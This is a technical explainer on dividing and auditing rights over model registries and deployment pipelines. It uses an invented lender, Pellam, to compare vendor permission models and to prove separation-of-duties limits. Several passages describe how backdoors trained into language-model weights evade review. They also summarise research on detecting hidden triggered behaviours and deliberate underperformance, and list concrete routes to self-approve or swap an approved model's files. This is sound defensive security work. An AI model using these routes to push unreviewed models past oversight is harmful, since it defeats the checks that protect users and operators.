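# Separating and Auditing Access to Model Registries and Production Deployment

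## What a model registry is and how a model reaches production

A model registry is the system an organisation uses to keep track of its trained machine-learning models. It records which versions exist, where their files are, how each was produced and which are approved for use. A deployment pipeline is the automation that takes a version from the registry and installs it on the servers that answer users. Anyone who controls both can release their own model to the public without a second person knowing. Many organisations therefore have reason to apply separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no single account can complete it. Under this rule, some accounts can change the registry, others can deploy models, and each system keeps its own log of who did what.

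A registry tracks the model artifact, meaning the files that make up a model. For a language model, these include the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, usually a prompt template, and sometimes program code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that teams typically version the weights and the tokenizer as a pair, because the model misreads its input if their vocabularies no longer match.

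### How a registry differs from trackers, storage and hubs

An experiment tracker is easy to confuse with a registry because the same product often supplies both. A tracker logs every training run with its settings and scores. According to MLflow's *AI Model Registry Management Checklist for MLOps Engineers*, a guide from a widely used open-source platform, a tracker may hold hundreds of runs, most of which never reach production, while the registry holds only the candidates that have passed some test.

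Plain file storage, such as a cloud storage bucket, holds model files but does not record their status. A folder with twelve sets of weights does not show which set is serving customers today or who approved its use. MLflow's *Shared Model Registry* distinguishes storage, which keeps the raw files, from a registry, which adds versions, stages, owners and approvals to them.

Sources differ on whether the term "registry" covers public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model for anyone else to download. Cesarano and Monperrus count Hugging Face as a registry. The *Overview* of Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit for running machine learning on server clusters, separates the registry, where teams record their own models, from a read-only catalog for browsing models from outside sources, including Hugging Face. Kubeflow's distinction is more useful for access control because an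 entry in an organisation's own registry can carry that organisation's approval, unlike a listing on a public hub. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

### What one entry contains

Take an invented company, Pellam, which lends money to small businesses. Pellam fine-tunes an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone may download) to read loan applications and write a recommendation for the staff who decide. It calls the result loan-reader. Six identities matter, an identity being any account that can hold rights, whether a person or a piece of software uses it:

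- the researcher, who writes the training code and starts training runs
- the training job, the software account under which a run executes
- the reviewer, who decides whether a version is fit for use
- the release pipeline, which is Pellam's deployment pipeline
- the serving cluster, the group of servers that loads the model and answers requests
- the log account, a separate cloud account that receives the records of what the other identities do

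Pellam's registry entry for the latest version of loan-reader looks like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Version | 12 |
| File location | storage bucket pellam-models, folder loan-reader/12 |
| Digest | a short value computed from the files, which changes if any file changes |
| Training history | run number, code commit, dataset snapshot, evaluation scores |
| Creator | training job |
| Approval status | approved, with the reviewer's name and the date |
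| Alias | production |

Real registries hold much the same information, though the digest is often optional or missing. AWS's *DescribeModelPackage*, the reference for reading an entry in Amazon's SageMaker registry, lists the version number, creator, last modifier, code commit, evaluation reports, approval status and lifecycle stage. It also has fields for the file location and for an ETag, an identifier that the storage service attaches to a stored file. AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition* marks both of those fields as optional. Databricks' *Get Model Version* lists a source location, a training run, the user who created the version and a status, but no digest. A team that wants to record one could put it in a free-form tag.

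This matters because many registries do not hold the files themselves. Hugging Face's *Registry* describes the registry in the company's Trackio tool, where linking a version creates a pointer to the files and leaves them where the experiment stored them. Databricks' workspace registry instead copies the model into storage that the registry manages. If an entry is a pointer without a digest, anyone who can write to the storage bucket can replace a version's files after review without changing the entry. Trackio's entries do include a digest of the file list, which a program could compare with the files to look for such changes.

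### From the training job to the servers

Version 12 began when the researcher started a training run. The training job wrote the finished weights and their companion files to storage, sent its settings and scores to the experiment tracker, and then registered the result. In MLflow, the first model under a given name becomes version 1, and each later registration raises the number. The new entry started with the status "pending".

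The reviewer then read the evaluation reports and changed the status to "approved". The suggested way to record this status in MLflow is as a tag on the version, while SageMaker has a built-in field with the values approved, rejected and pending manual approval.

The reviewer then moved the "production" alias from version 11 to version 12. An alias is a movable label that points to one version at a time. Programs that request the production version of loan-reader get whichever version the alias points to, so Pellam can change models without editing those programs. Promotion is the decision and the recorded step that make a version eligible for production, and in Trackio, moving the alias is the promotion. Moving the alias back to version 11 would reverse it.

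The release pipeline looked up which version held the alias, got the files' location from the registry, fetched them and passed them to the serving cluster. In Kubeflow's *Getting started*, for example, the operator names a registered model and version in the request for a new service. The loader described in pkg.go.dev's *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* reads the name and version from that request and looks up the original file location in the registry. It also has a destination folder for the model on the serving side. Cautious teams first send the new version a small share of traffic; MLflow suggests 5–10% for 30 to 60 minutes before the full switch.

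Some products combine these steps. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that under SageMaker's project templates, setting a model version to "approved" automatically starts its deployment. Changing an approved version to "rejected" starts a deployment of the latest version that is still approved. So a reviewer at a company with this set-up, who may think of the job as giving an opinion, can change what customers see by approving or rejecting a version. Snowflake, a data platform with its own registry, offers a scheme in which production code always calls a model's default version. The first version anyone logs automatically becomes the default and can be used without approval. For teams that need to prevent this, Snowflake suggests logging a first version that only throws an error.

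### The five rights

Pellam's sequence involves five separate rights: reading a model's files, registering a version, approving it, moving an alias, and deploying. The training job can register versions, the reviewer can approve them and move the alias, and the release pipeline can read the files and deploy the model. The researcher can also read the files, because comparing versions is part of the work.

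Some vendors split these rights more finely. In Snowflake, a role with the USAGE privilege on a model can run it and list its versions but cannot get its weights or code, while a role with READ can get the files. The Weights & Biases registry treats moving an alias as a separate right, according to the company's *Reference an artifact version with aliases*. Any ordinary member of a registry can move an unprotected alias, but once an administrator has marked an alias such as "production" as protected, only administrators can attach it to a version or remove it.

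In Snowflake's two simplest promotion schemes, the model's owner decides what goes live. Snowflake describes two others for organisations in which data scientists lack that authority. In one, a separate production role controls a tag that names the live version. In the other, a role other than the owner copies approved versions into a production area with its own access rules.

### Theft and unauthorised change

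Someone who misuses these rights can do Pellam two different kinds of harm, and the rights needed for each are not the same.

An attacker needs only the read right to steal a model. Copying version 12 changes nothing in the registry and touches no server, so neither the reviewer's approval nor a lock on the production alias prevents it. The researcher, the release pipeline and the serving cluster all handle the files in their normal work, and an intruder who takes over any one of them can make a copy. Reducing the number of identities that can read the files lowers this risk, but removing the researcher's deploy right does not. Snowflake's USAGE privilege is a practical way to limit read access, because most people who need a model's answers don't need its weights.

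A tampered version of loan-reader in the registry can't affect any loans until something serves it. An attacker might get the version registered, approved and promoted through the official process, or might replace the files behind an entry that is already approved. An attacker might also leave the registry alone and change how requests are routed. Cesarano and Monperrus describe traffic-splitting rules on the serving side that can send users' requests to a different model version without changing any artifact. They add that deployment pipelines commonly hold credentials for both model registries and production clusters. Pellam's release pipeline is therefore more useful to an attacker than the researcher's account, even though no person ever logs in to it.

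### Why a changed model is hard to spot

Suppose a programmer at Pellam added a line to the loan software that favoured any applicant whose cover letter contained a certain phrase. A colleague comparing the old code with the new would see the line. If someone instead trained the same preference into loan-reader's weights, comparing the two files would show a very large number of small numerical changes. The trained preference would be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that people can work out what code, prompt templates and configuration files do by reading them, but cannot do so with trained weights.

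A digest shows that version 12 differs from version 11, but it can't distinguish tampering from honest retraining, which also changes the digest. Pellam can't easily check version 12 by training it again, either. With ordinary software, given a suitable build process, a second party can compile the same source code and compare the two results bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that training rules this out because graphics processor scheduling and numerical rounding vary from run to run, and the differences compound over millions of steps. According to MLflow, fixing the random seed, dataset and software environment should reproduce an identical file. That may well work for a small classifier on one machine, but for a language model trained across many processors, Cesarano and Monperrus's argument is more convincing.

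Tampering with a model is also harder to notice than a bad change to code, which often causes a crash or an error message. A tampered model tends to keep returning plausible answers, and the usual dashboards, which track speed and error rates, show no problem.

Researchers are developing ways to interpret the difference between two versions of a model, with encouraging but narrow results. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of small weight changes, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic only when the user's message opened with a secret code. They then trained an add-on that lets an altered model describe its own alteration. On 100 changes held back for testing, these descriptions averaged 4.76 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked the altered models 20 ordinary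 questions without the code. The add-on can therefore find behaviour that normal testing misses almost completely. However, it was trained on 4,660 examples of the same sort of tampering, and an add-on trained for one of the paper's two tasks was "essentially useless" on the other. This limits its value to defenders, who seldom know in advance what sort of tampering to train for.

The method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs no such examples. It runs the original and the altered model over ordinary web text, compares the scores each gives to every possible next word or word fragment, and lists the words and fragments that the altered model most often favours. On models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass turned up words related to about a third of the biases, which gives an investigator a useful start. Human experts struggle as well. The paper describes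 an exercise with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified one correctly.

Pellam's reviewer is in a weaker position than any of these auditors, who knew there might be something to find. In practice, the reviewer bases approval on test scores and the record of who trained version 12 and with what data and code. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody can reconstruct that record afterwards, because repeating the training would produce a different model. If the training job's record of its run is missing or false, there is no second copy to check it against.

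## What separation of duties guarantees and what it assumes

Pellam's reviewer cannot spot a tampered version of loan-reader by reading its weights, so protecting customers depends heavily on how many accounts an attacker must control to get such a version to them. Separation of duties is a rule about that number. Computer scientists have defined the rule exactly, so a company can calculate its own number, but the result can mislead if the definition's assumptions don't hold.

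### Two keys, invoices and roles

Banks and armies used the "two-man rule" long before computers existed. In computing, the idea goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The second keyholder therefore also guards against the first one's honest mistakes.

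Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder listed as a separate principle, gives each identity only the rights its task needs. A company can follow it fully and still have no separation of duties. If Pellam defined the researcher's job as training, approving and deploying models, the researcher would need all three rights and would control the whole process alone.

Clark and Wilson applied the principle to commercial fraud in 1987. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, retells their example of a purchase in four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking that the goods have arrived, and authorising payment. Clark and Wilson divided the steps among several people because a computer cannot observe the warehouse directly. Each person compares the records with something they can see, so a false record has to get past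 all of them. This reasoning fits models less well than invoices. Pellam's reviewer has no goods to count, and if the test scores come from the training job, the reviewer is checking the researcher's account of the model against itself. The closest equivalent to checking the goods is for the reviewer to run independent tests on data the researcher has never seen.

Many systems now assign rights to roles and roles to people. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), the American standard for such systems, includes two kinds of separation. Static separation limits which combinations of roles a person may hold. A company might decide that nobody may hold three of the four roles in purchasing. Dynamic separation limits which roles a person may use at the same time. Someone may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but has to close the cash drawer before switching to the supervisor role.

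Li and colleagues point out that a limit on using two roles at once does not separate duties, because a user can log in under one role, do half the task, log out, and finish it under the other. The limit reduces the damage any one session can do, so they class it as a form of least privilege. Pellam would gain almost nothing from a ban on training and approving in the same session, since the two steps may be days apart.

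Another kind of dynamic separation applies to each item rather than each session. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) proposes that people may perform any step within their authority, provided they have performed no other step on the same item. A purchasing officer can enter invoices and verify other people's, but can never verify their own. Under this rule, two engineers at Pellam could take turns training and reviewing, as long as neither approved a version from their own training run.

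Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, catalogued these variants and judged static separation too rigid for real organisations. Nash and Poland warn that staff will borrow a password to get around a rigid rule if it excludes the only authorised person in the office at lunchtime. They propose letting a colleague redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, so that the excluded person can do the later one.

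That objection applies only to people, who take breaks and sometimes need to help with a backlog of reviews. Pellam can therefore statically separate its software accounts, such as those for training jobs, and keep the more flexible rule for staff. The flexible rule requires a reliable record of who did what to each version.

Static separation has a gap when people change jobs. Suppose a researcher registers version 13 of a model on Friday, loses the right to register models on joining the review team on Monday, and then approves version 13. Static separation doesn't prevent this because the researcher never held both rights at the same time. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling unfinished tasks when someone loses a right, or keeping a history of those tasks.

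### The formal statement

The definition that Li and colleagues give starts with P, the set of rights that a sensitive task requires, and a number k. The policy is that no group of fewer than k identities may together hold all of P. If R(u) stands for the rights that identity u holds, then for every choice of k − 1 identities

R(u₁) ∪ R(u₂) ∪ … ∪ R(uₖ₋₁) must not contain all of P.

The number k must be at least 2 and at most the number of rights in P. Groups with fewer than k − 1 members don't need testing, because adding members to a group never removes any of its rights.

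In their worked example of the purchase, Alice can confirm that goods have arrived and authorise payment, Bob can place orders and process invoices, and Carl can only place orders. The company wants ordering and paying to require at least two people, and all four steps to require at least three. It meets the first requirement because nobody can both order and pay, but it fails the second because Alice and Bob can complete all four steps between them.

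Li and colleagues proved that checking such a policy is coNP-complete. If an arrangement is unsafe, naming the offending group is a quick way to prove it. Confirming that a large arrangement is safe may be far harder, because in the worst case the work required by every known method grows very quickly with the size of the problem. The proof shows that a fast method for this check would also quickly solve the set-covering problem, which asks whether a fixed number of overlapping sets can cover every item on a list.

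The theorem is little obstacle to checking a model registry. The check is easy when k is small. With k = 2, a program only has to look for a single identity that holds every right in P. Li and colleagues mention a European bank with about 40,000 users, where checking every possible group would take 40,000 lookups for k = 2, about 800 million pairs for k = 3 and more than 10 trillion groups of three for k = 4. The check is also manageable when P is short. If P contains three rights, an identity can hold only seven different non-empty combinations of them, so the program can compare those combinations instead of 40,000 individual users.

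Companies often check instead that nobody holds two roles they have declared mutually exclusive, which a computer can do quickly. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether those exclusions achieve the policy is coNP-complete, even for pairs of roles and k = 2. General-purpose logic solvers can answer most such cases in practice. A more ordinary danger is that someone changes what a role includes. Suppose Pellam makes "model developer" and "release operator" exclusive, and an engineer later adds the deploy right to the developer role to fix an urgent fault. The exclusion check still passes because nobody holds both roles, but every developer can now deploy.

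### Counting Pellam's smallest group

The task to prevent at Pellam is putting a version of loan-reader into production without a genuine review. P consists of the rights to register, approve and deploy. Approving here includes moving the production alias, since the reviewer does both. We assume for now that the serving cluster is sound and loads only versions whose registry entry has the status "approved".

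When Pellam was smaller, the researcher held all three rights. The split took them away and left the other identities as they were.

| Identity | Register | Approve | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | before the split only | before the split only | before the split only |
| Training job | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Release pipeline | no | no | yes |
| Serving cluster | no | no | no |
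| Log account | no | no | no |

Before the split, the researcher alone holds all three rights, so the smallest group that holds them all has one member. After it, each of the six identities holds at most one right, so no pair can hold all three. The training job, the reviewer and the release pipeline together hold all three, so the smallest group now has three members and Pellam meets the policy for k = 3.

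Separation of duties depends heavily on the assumption that the serving cluster checks a model's approval status before it goes live. If nothing checks it, an attacker needs only the deploy right to put any file in front of customers. P then contains only that right, and the smallest group that can carry out the attack is one person, however accounts are arranged.

Even with the check in place, a release requires three accounts to take part, but an attacker can succeed without controlling all three. The release pipeline installs whatever version has the production alias, so an attacker who controls the training job and the reviewer's account does not need to control the pipeline. If the reviewer is honest but the tests miss a backdoor, controlling the training job is enough. When the reviewer cannot see a model's faults, separation cannot ensure that failures happen only through collusion,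 which is the purpose ANSI gives for it.

### Rights that lead to other rights

Li and colleagues assume that holding one right never gives someone another. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is often false for deployment systems. For instance, under the SageMaker templates that start a deployment on approval, anyone who can approve a model can in effect deploy it.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the general problem by asking whether someone called O'Hara could get access to file X. To answer this, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the list of people who have access, can change who controls that list, and so on.

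Pellam can allow for this by working out which rights each identity could obtain:

1. List the rights that the identity holds directly.
2. Add any right that it can grant to itself.
3. Add all the rights of any account that it controls or whose code it writes.
4. Repeat until the list stops growing, and then look for the smallest group again.

The researcher holds none of the three rights directly, but can register a version by writing the code that the training job runs. Suppose the release pipeline also runs a test script from the researcher's code repository before each deployment, under the pipeline's own account. The researcher can then deploy a version by putting deployment commands in the script. Only the third right still requires the reviewer, so the smallest group that can exercise all three rights falls to two people.

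It falls to one if the pipeline can also write to the registry. Pellam might allow this so the pipeline can record test results as tags on each version. If the approval status is also a tag, and one permission covers all tags, the researcher's script can mark its own version "approved" without any change to the table of direct rights.

A seventh identity, Pellam's cloud administrator, holds none of the three rights but can grant roles, and could therefore take all three within minutes. The serving cluster is another weak point, because anyone who controls its machines can turn off the approval check or load a different file.

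Senior roles can have the same effect unintentionally. In the proposal behind the ANSI standard, Ferraiolo (2001) gives the example of John, who is assigned only the cashier supervisor role but inherits the rights of the cashier and accounting roles. If Pellam created a "head of machine learning" role above both its developers and its release operators, whoever held it would inherit the rights of both. The standard's static separation rules cover inherited roles, but someone filling in a table by hand may easily miss them.

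Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) observe that trusting administrators completely is often impractical, and that safety then becomes a real issue. "Safety" here means that no permitted series of changes can end with someone holding a right they should not have. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan and Ray (2025) showed that analyzing safety is coNP-complete under mild assumptions for next-generation access control, a newer model that bases decisions on attributes of users and resources. Their algorithm is much faster than brute force, but real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes brought it close to its worst case. Such exclusions are a common way to separate duties, so the analysis may be slowest for the companies that need it most.

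### When two accounts fail together

A second account reduces risk only to the extent that it can stay secure when the first is compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two accounts has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. A single account with all the rights would have a 2% chance of being compromised, so splitting the rights reduces the risk fiftyfold.

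Now suppose that both accounts use the same login system, and that a tenth of compromises come through it and hit both at once. The chance of a shared compromise is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Each account also has a 0.018 chance of falling separately, and 0.018 × 0.018 adds 0.000324. The total is about 0.0023, so the reduction is about ninefold. With p for the yearly chance of compromise and s for the shared fraction, the chance that both fall is approximately

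sp + ((1 − s)p)².

| Share of compromises that hit both accounts | Chance that both fall in a year | Reduction compared with one account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 50-fold |
| 1% | 0.0006 | 34-fold |
| 10% | 0.0023 | 9-fold |
| 50% | 0.0101 | 2-fold |

Adding a third account behind the same login system barely helps. If 10% of compromises hit all three accounts, the chance of losing them all is still about 0.0020. With only two accounts, cutting that share from 10% to 1% lowers the chance of losing both to 0.0006. On these numbers, Pellam should give the reviewer and the release pipeline separate login systems before considering a second reviewer.

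Independence is an optimistic assumption even without a shared login. It implies that an attacker who has taken over the reviewer's account still has only a 2% chance of getting into the release pipeline. But that attacker now has a strong reason to try, and may have access to internal messages that explain how the pipeline works.

However, dividing a task among more accounts can make a model easier to steal if each new account needs to read the weights, because an attacker has to compromise only one account with that access. If each of the three identities that handle the model's files has an independent 2% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

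### Collusion and shared administrators

A policy with k = 3 offers no protection against three cooperating identities. Simon and Zurko explain that it still deters fraud because fraud then requires a conspiracy, which is more likely to be discovered than one person acting alone. ANSI recommends giving the separate steps to people with different skills or divergent interests. If Pellam's reviewer reported to the researcher, or shared a bonus for shipping on time, the two would still satisfy the formula but would have a strong incentive to agree.

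Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for each operation, so that conspirators could work together only by luck. Suppose Pellam had five reviewers and one was corrupt. A random draw would assign a dishonest researcher the corrupt reviewer one time in five. If the researcher could withdraw a version and resubmit it for a fresh draw, three attempts would raise the chance to 49%. A resubmitted version therefore has to keep the reviewer it was first assigned.

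Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device that combined several of these ideas. Financial institutions used several thousand of these devices to authenticate payment instructions. Each device divided its authorising officers into a Green team and a Yellow team. Management activated one or two officers from each team every day, and each instruction needed approval from both teams. But the managers who activated the officers could also change passwords and be authorising officers themselves, so management might be able to bypass the two-team requirement. According to Simon and Zurko, the documentation even suggested that small companies could let the same people be both managers and authorising officers.

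Divergent interests and fear of exposure do not restrain software accounts. An attacker who controls both the training job and the release pipeline does not have to persuade either of them, and neither will report the other. Simon and Zurko therefore want duties divided between users, not just accounts, with all of one person's accounts grouped together. ANSI defines a user as a human being for simplicity, but notes that the concept could extend to machines and autonomous agents. Four of Pellam's six identities are software, so the company needs to count twice, once for accounts and once for the people who control them. If one engineer maintains both the training job and the release pipeline, those two accounts count as one person.

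A shared administrator reduces the second count to one, however carefully Pellam has divided the accounts. Appointing separate administrators for the registry and the serving cluster would only partly help, because the cluster's administrator could still load any file without touching the registry. To restore the count to two, Pellam would have to require a second person to approve changes to the cluster, to role assignments, and to the approval requirement itself.

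## Dividing registry and deployment rights among people, jobs and agents

Pellam now has to use its platform's permission settings to separate registering, approving and deploying models. Some platforms have a separate permission for each step. Others cover several steps with one permission, so a company that uses them has to add its own controls or accept that one account can do more than it should.

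### What each platform can separate

The table covers seven platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Vertex AI, which are Microsoft's and Google's services for building and running models.

| Platform | Can an account register versions without being able to approve them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow (open source) | Not reliably | One right covers registering, tagging and moving aliases |
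| Databricks Unity Catalog | Yes | It has a register-only privilege and approval tags that only chosen people can set |
| Amazon SageMaker | Yes | Creating an entry and updating it are separate actions |
| Azure Machine Learning | Not with the built-in roles | The standard roles are broad, but companies can define narrower ones |
| Google Vertex AI | Only with added controls | Uploading and deploying are separate permissions, but there is no approval status |
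| Snowflake | Yes | A second role can control a tag or a production area |
| Hugging Face | Yes, through pull requests | Direct write access covers every file in a model's repository |

MLflow's open-source server is the hardest of these to divide. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, registering a version, tagging it and moving an alias all require the right to update the model. If Pellam's training job can register version 13, it can also tag version 13 as approved and give it the production alias. Whoever creates a model's name also gets full control over the model, including the power to grant rights to others, so an administrator should create the name "loan-reader" before the training job first runs.

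MLflow 3.17 improves on this with separate grants for a model and for its versions, as described in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. The training job could edit versions while only reading the model's main entry. MLflow doesn't specify which grant governs aliases, and a job that can edit versions can probably still tag one as approved.

Workspaces, isolated areas of one MLflow server, offer a firmer boundary. Pellam could let the reviewer start a job that copies a version into a production workspace where the training job has no role. According to MLflow's *Workspace Permissions*, whoever creates a workspace automatically becomes its administrator. Pellam should choose that person carefully, because MLflow's new option for denying a specific right has no effect on workspace administrators.

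In Databricks, the CREATE MODEL VERSION privilege lets an account register a model version but not run, change or tag one, according to the company's *Unity Catalog privileges reference*. According to older documentation from Microsoft, which offers Databricks on Azure, only a model's owner can register a version, and the owner can also move aliases. Training jobs set up under that rule may still own their models.

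Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes a deployment job that stops at an approval step until someone sets a tag to "Approved". A company can require separate tags from its legal and security teams, or bar the model's owner from setting the tag. Databricks still labels this mechanism experimental.

| Identity | Rights on loan-reader |
|---|---|
| Training job | CREATE MODEL VERSION |
| Reviewer | EXECUTE, to test versions; APPLY TAG; ASSIGN on the approval tag |
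| Release pipeline | EXECUTE, plus the right to change what the servers run |
| Promotion account, used for nothing else | Ownership, which includes moving aliases |

Two broader privileges, ALL PRIVILEGES and MANAGE, can weaken this arrangement. ALL PRIVILEGES covers registering, tagging and running a model, and automatically includes any relevant privilege Databricks adds later. A restricted approval tag still needs its own permission, which is a good reason to use such a tag. Someone with MANAGE can grant themselves any privilege they lack on the model. EXECUTE also lets its holder download the model's files, so Pellam should grant it sparingly.

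In SageMaker, approving a model means updating its existing registry entry, and a company can allow or block that update separately from registration. In the first part of AWS's *Govern models with MLflow and Amazon SageMaker AI Model Registry sync*, everyone works in one cloud account. Data scientists can register a model and move it to staging, but a sample rule blocks any update that would set its lifecycle stage to "production".

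That rule leaves a gap because lifecycle stage and approval status are separate fields, and the pipeline in the guide's second part starts when the approval status becomes "approved". If Pellam copied both designs and the researcher's role could still update an entry's other fields, the researcher could approve a version without changing its stage, and the pipeline would deploy it. Pellam would need a second rule to stop the researcher from changing the approval status.

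Snowflake's scheme with a separate production area relies on a role that copies models into that area. In Snowflake's example, this role is granted both the model owner's role and the production role, so anyone who holds it can alter a model and then promote it. The copying role needs only read access to the original model, so Pellam could grant it that instead of the owner's role.

Azure's built-in Contributor role lets its holder edit and deploy models, according to Microsoft's *Manage access to Azure Machine Learning workspaces*. The registry's standard user role lets its holder read, write and delete anything in the registry. Pellam would have to write custom roles to stop the researcher from deploying models. On Vertex AI, it would have to record approval in a label, for example, and control who can edit that label. On Hugging Face, the training job could propose each new version as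 a pull request, which the reviewer would merge.

Even one vendor's products can differ in how finely they divide permissions. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker with MLflow* lists separate permissions for individual operations on its managed MLflow tracking servers, such as creating a model version. For MLflow Apps, a related product, AWS's *Set up IAM permissions for MLflow Apps* lists a single permission that covers all calls to MLflow. A team should therefore check the permission list for the exact product it plans to buy.

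### Separate cloud accounts

A cloud account is a walled-off area of a provider's service with its own users, permissions and storage. The second part of AWS's guide spreads the work across several of them. With three, Pellam's next release would go as follows:

1. An administrator shares the central MLflow service with the development account and lets that account use the central storage bucket.
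2. The training job registers version 13 from the development account. The entry appears in the central registry as pending, with its test scores and training history.
3. The central account shares the entry with the deployment account, which can then view and deploy the version but not approve it.
4. The reviewer, whom AWS calls the governance officer, examines version 13 in the central account and approves it.
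5. The approval triggers the release pipeline in the deployment account.
6. The pipeline, which an engineer maintains, reads the files from the central bucket and updates the servers.

AWS describes a dedicated deployment account as common, but its sample code runs the pipeline and the servers in the development account. This setup would remove much of the benefit for Pellam, because anyone who could start a server in the development account could load a model that had never been in the registry.

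Separate accounts protect better than separate roles against mistakes in permission settings. Within one AWS account, a role can usually open a bucket if either the role's own policy or the bucket's policy allows it, so a mistake in either one can expose the bucket. When the role and the bucket are in different accounts, both policies have to allow access. Separate accounts can also have separate administrators, and an intruder who gains full control of the development account has no rights in the deployment account beyond those Pellam has granted. This advantage disappears if the same person administers all three accounts.

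AWS also describes a hybrid design for regulated companies that don't want data scientists writing to the central account. The data scientist registers a model in the development account's registry, and a model owner there approves it. That approval starts a job that copies the model into the central account, where the governance officer also checks and approves it.

The hybrid design is stricter about registration but weaker about deployment. In AWS's version, the engineer deploys the model that the development account approved, not the central copy, so the original could still reach customers even if the governance officer rejected the copy. Pellam could fix this by deploying only the central copy, which AWS designed to work without any files from the development account.

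### When moving an alias deploys a model

If production code names the alias each time it calls the model, as in Snowflake's alias scheme, moving the alias to version 13 changes the answers customers get from the next call onward. Whoever moves it has in effect deployed version 13, even if they have no permissions on the servers.

This can give unexpected people the power to deploy. On Databricks, only a model's owner or a top-level administrator can set an alias, according to *Uc Registered Models*. If the researcher created loan-reader and still owns it, and the servers load whichever version has the alias, the researcher can deploy alone. Storing the model in a catalog called "prod" doesn't prevent this. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* explains that the catalog determines who has which rights, while aliases indicate which version is live.

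SageMaker's rule against promotion to production can also fail to block this route. The rule applies when someone uses an alias in AWS's special format, because such an alias changes the model's lifecycle stage. An ordinary MLflow alias called "production" doesn't change the stage, so if Pellam's servers followed that alias, the rule would not stop the researcher from moving it.

Pellam can close this gap in two ways. It can treat moving the alias as deployment and allow only the promotion account to do it. Or it can write the exact version number into the servers' configuration and require a second person to approve each change. The alias would then be just a label. A fixed version number is safer, but it makes a rollback slower because someone must edit the configuration and get approval.

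### Changing the files behind an entry

In AWS's central design, the model files sit in a storage bucket that the registry's permissions don't protect. The development account needs permission to write to that bucket so the data scientist can save models. But an intruder in that account could use the same permission to overwrite the file for version 13 after the reviewer had approved it. The registry entry would still show the reviewer's name and the original test scores, but the pipeline would get the intruder's file the next time it fetched version 13.

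The hybrid design doesn't fully solve the problem. The copying job runs with the development account's rights and can write to the central bucket, even though AWS describes the central account as receiving only approved copies. Pellam could instead run the job under an identity in the central account that reads from the development bucket and writes to a bucket that nobody in development can change.

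Other settings can open the same route. In AWS's guidance for companies with several cloud accounts, data scientists store model files in a shared account that also holds the container images (packages of software that servers run). If they can replace an image there, they can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. In Azure Machine Learning, even users with the read-only role can view the credentials for a workspace's data stores. If those credentials allow writing, these users could replace a model's files.

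Pellam should therefore list everyone who can write to the bucket alongside everyone who can edit the registry, and treat both groups as able to change the model. A narrower bucket policy helps, but some administrator will always be able to change that policy. To catch a swapped file, the servers need to compare the files they load with the ones the reviewer approved.

### Credentials for jobs

Three of Pellam's identities (the training job, the release pipeline and the serving cluster) are software that has to log in without a person present. Teams often give all such software one shared token, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who steals it can register, approve and deploy models, and the logs show the same name for every step. MLflow recommends using dedicated service accounts for pipelines instead of people's own credentials, and letting most engineers register models but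 not promote them.

Pellam should go further and give each job its own identity, with credentials that expire soon after the job ends. If an intruder copies a one-hour credential from a training machine, it will be useless by the next day, while a shared token might work until someone notices the theft. Expiry helps less if the intruder still controls the machine, because they can request a new credential whenever the old one runs out.

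A long training run doesn't need permission to register anything until it finishes. Pellam could have the training job only write its files to a temporary folder, and have a short second job register them. The researcher's code, which runs for hours and uses many third-party packages, would then never have permission to change the registry.

Not every registry makes it easy to separate access for people, jobs and agents. MLflow's built-in login uses a username and password, and a job that keeps them in MLflow's credentials file leaves the password unencrypted on disk. The login page doesn't limit attempts, and the first administrator account starts with a default password that MLflow publishes. Companies can connect a different login method, although the example MLflow provides is not intended for production use. For SageMaker, AWS's MLflow add-on lets a program supply its own login session,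 so a job can use one set of credentials for the registry and another for everything else.

With Databricks' deployment jobs, the right to register a model version can give someone much broader access. Registering a new version automatically starts the deployment job, which runs with the model owner's credentials. Databricks warns that anyone who can register a version can therefore run arbitrary code in that job. A model's files may include code, which runs when the job loads the model for evaluation, before the reviewer has seen the results.

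Databricks advises running the job under a service account with minimal permissions. This helps, but in the simplest example one job evaluates the model, waits for approval and then deploys it, so the untested model's code runs under an account that has the right to deploy. Pellam would be safer with two jobs, one that can only read and test models and another that can deploy but never loads a model before approval.

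### Coding and operations agents

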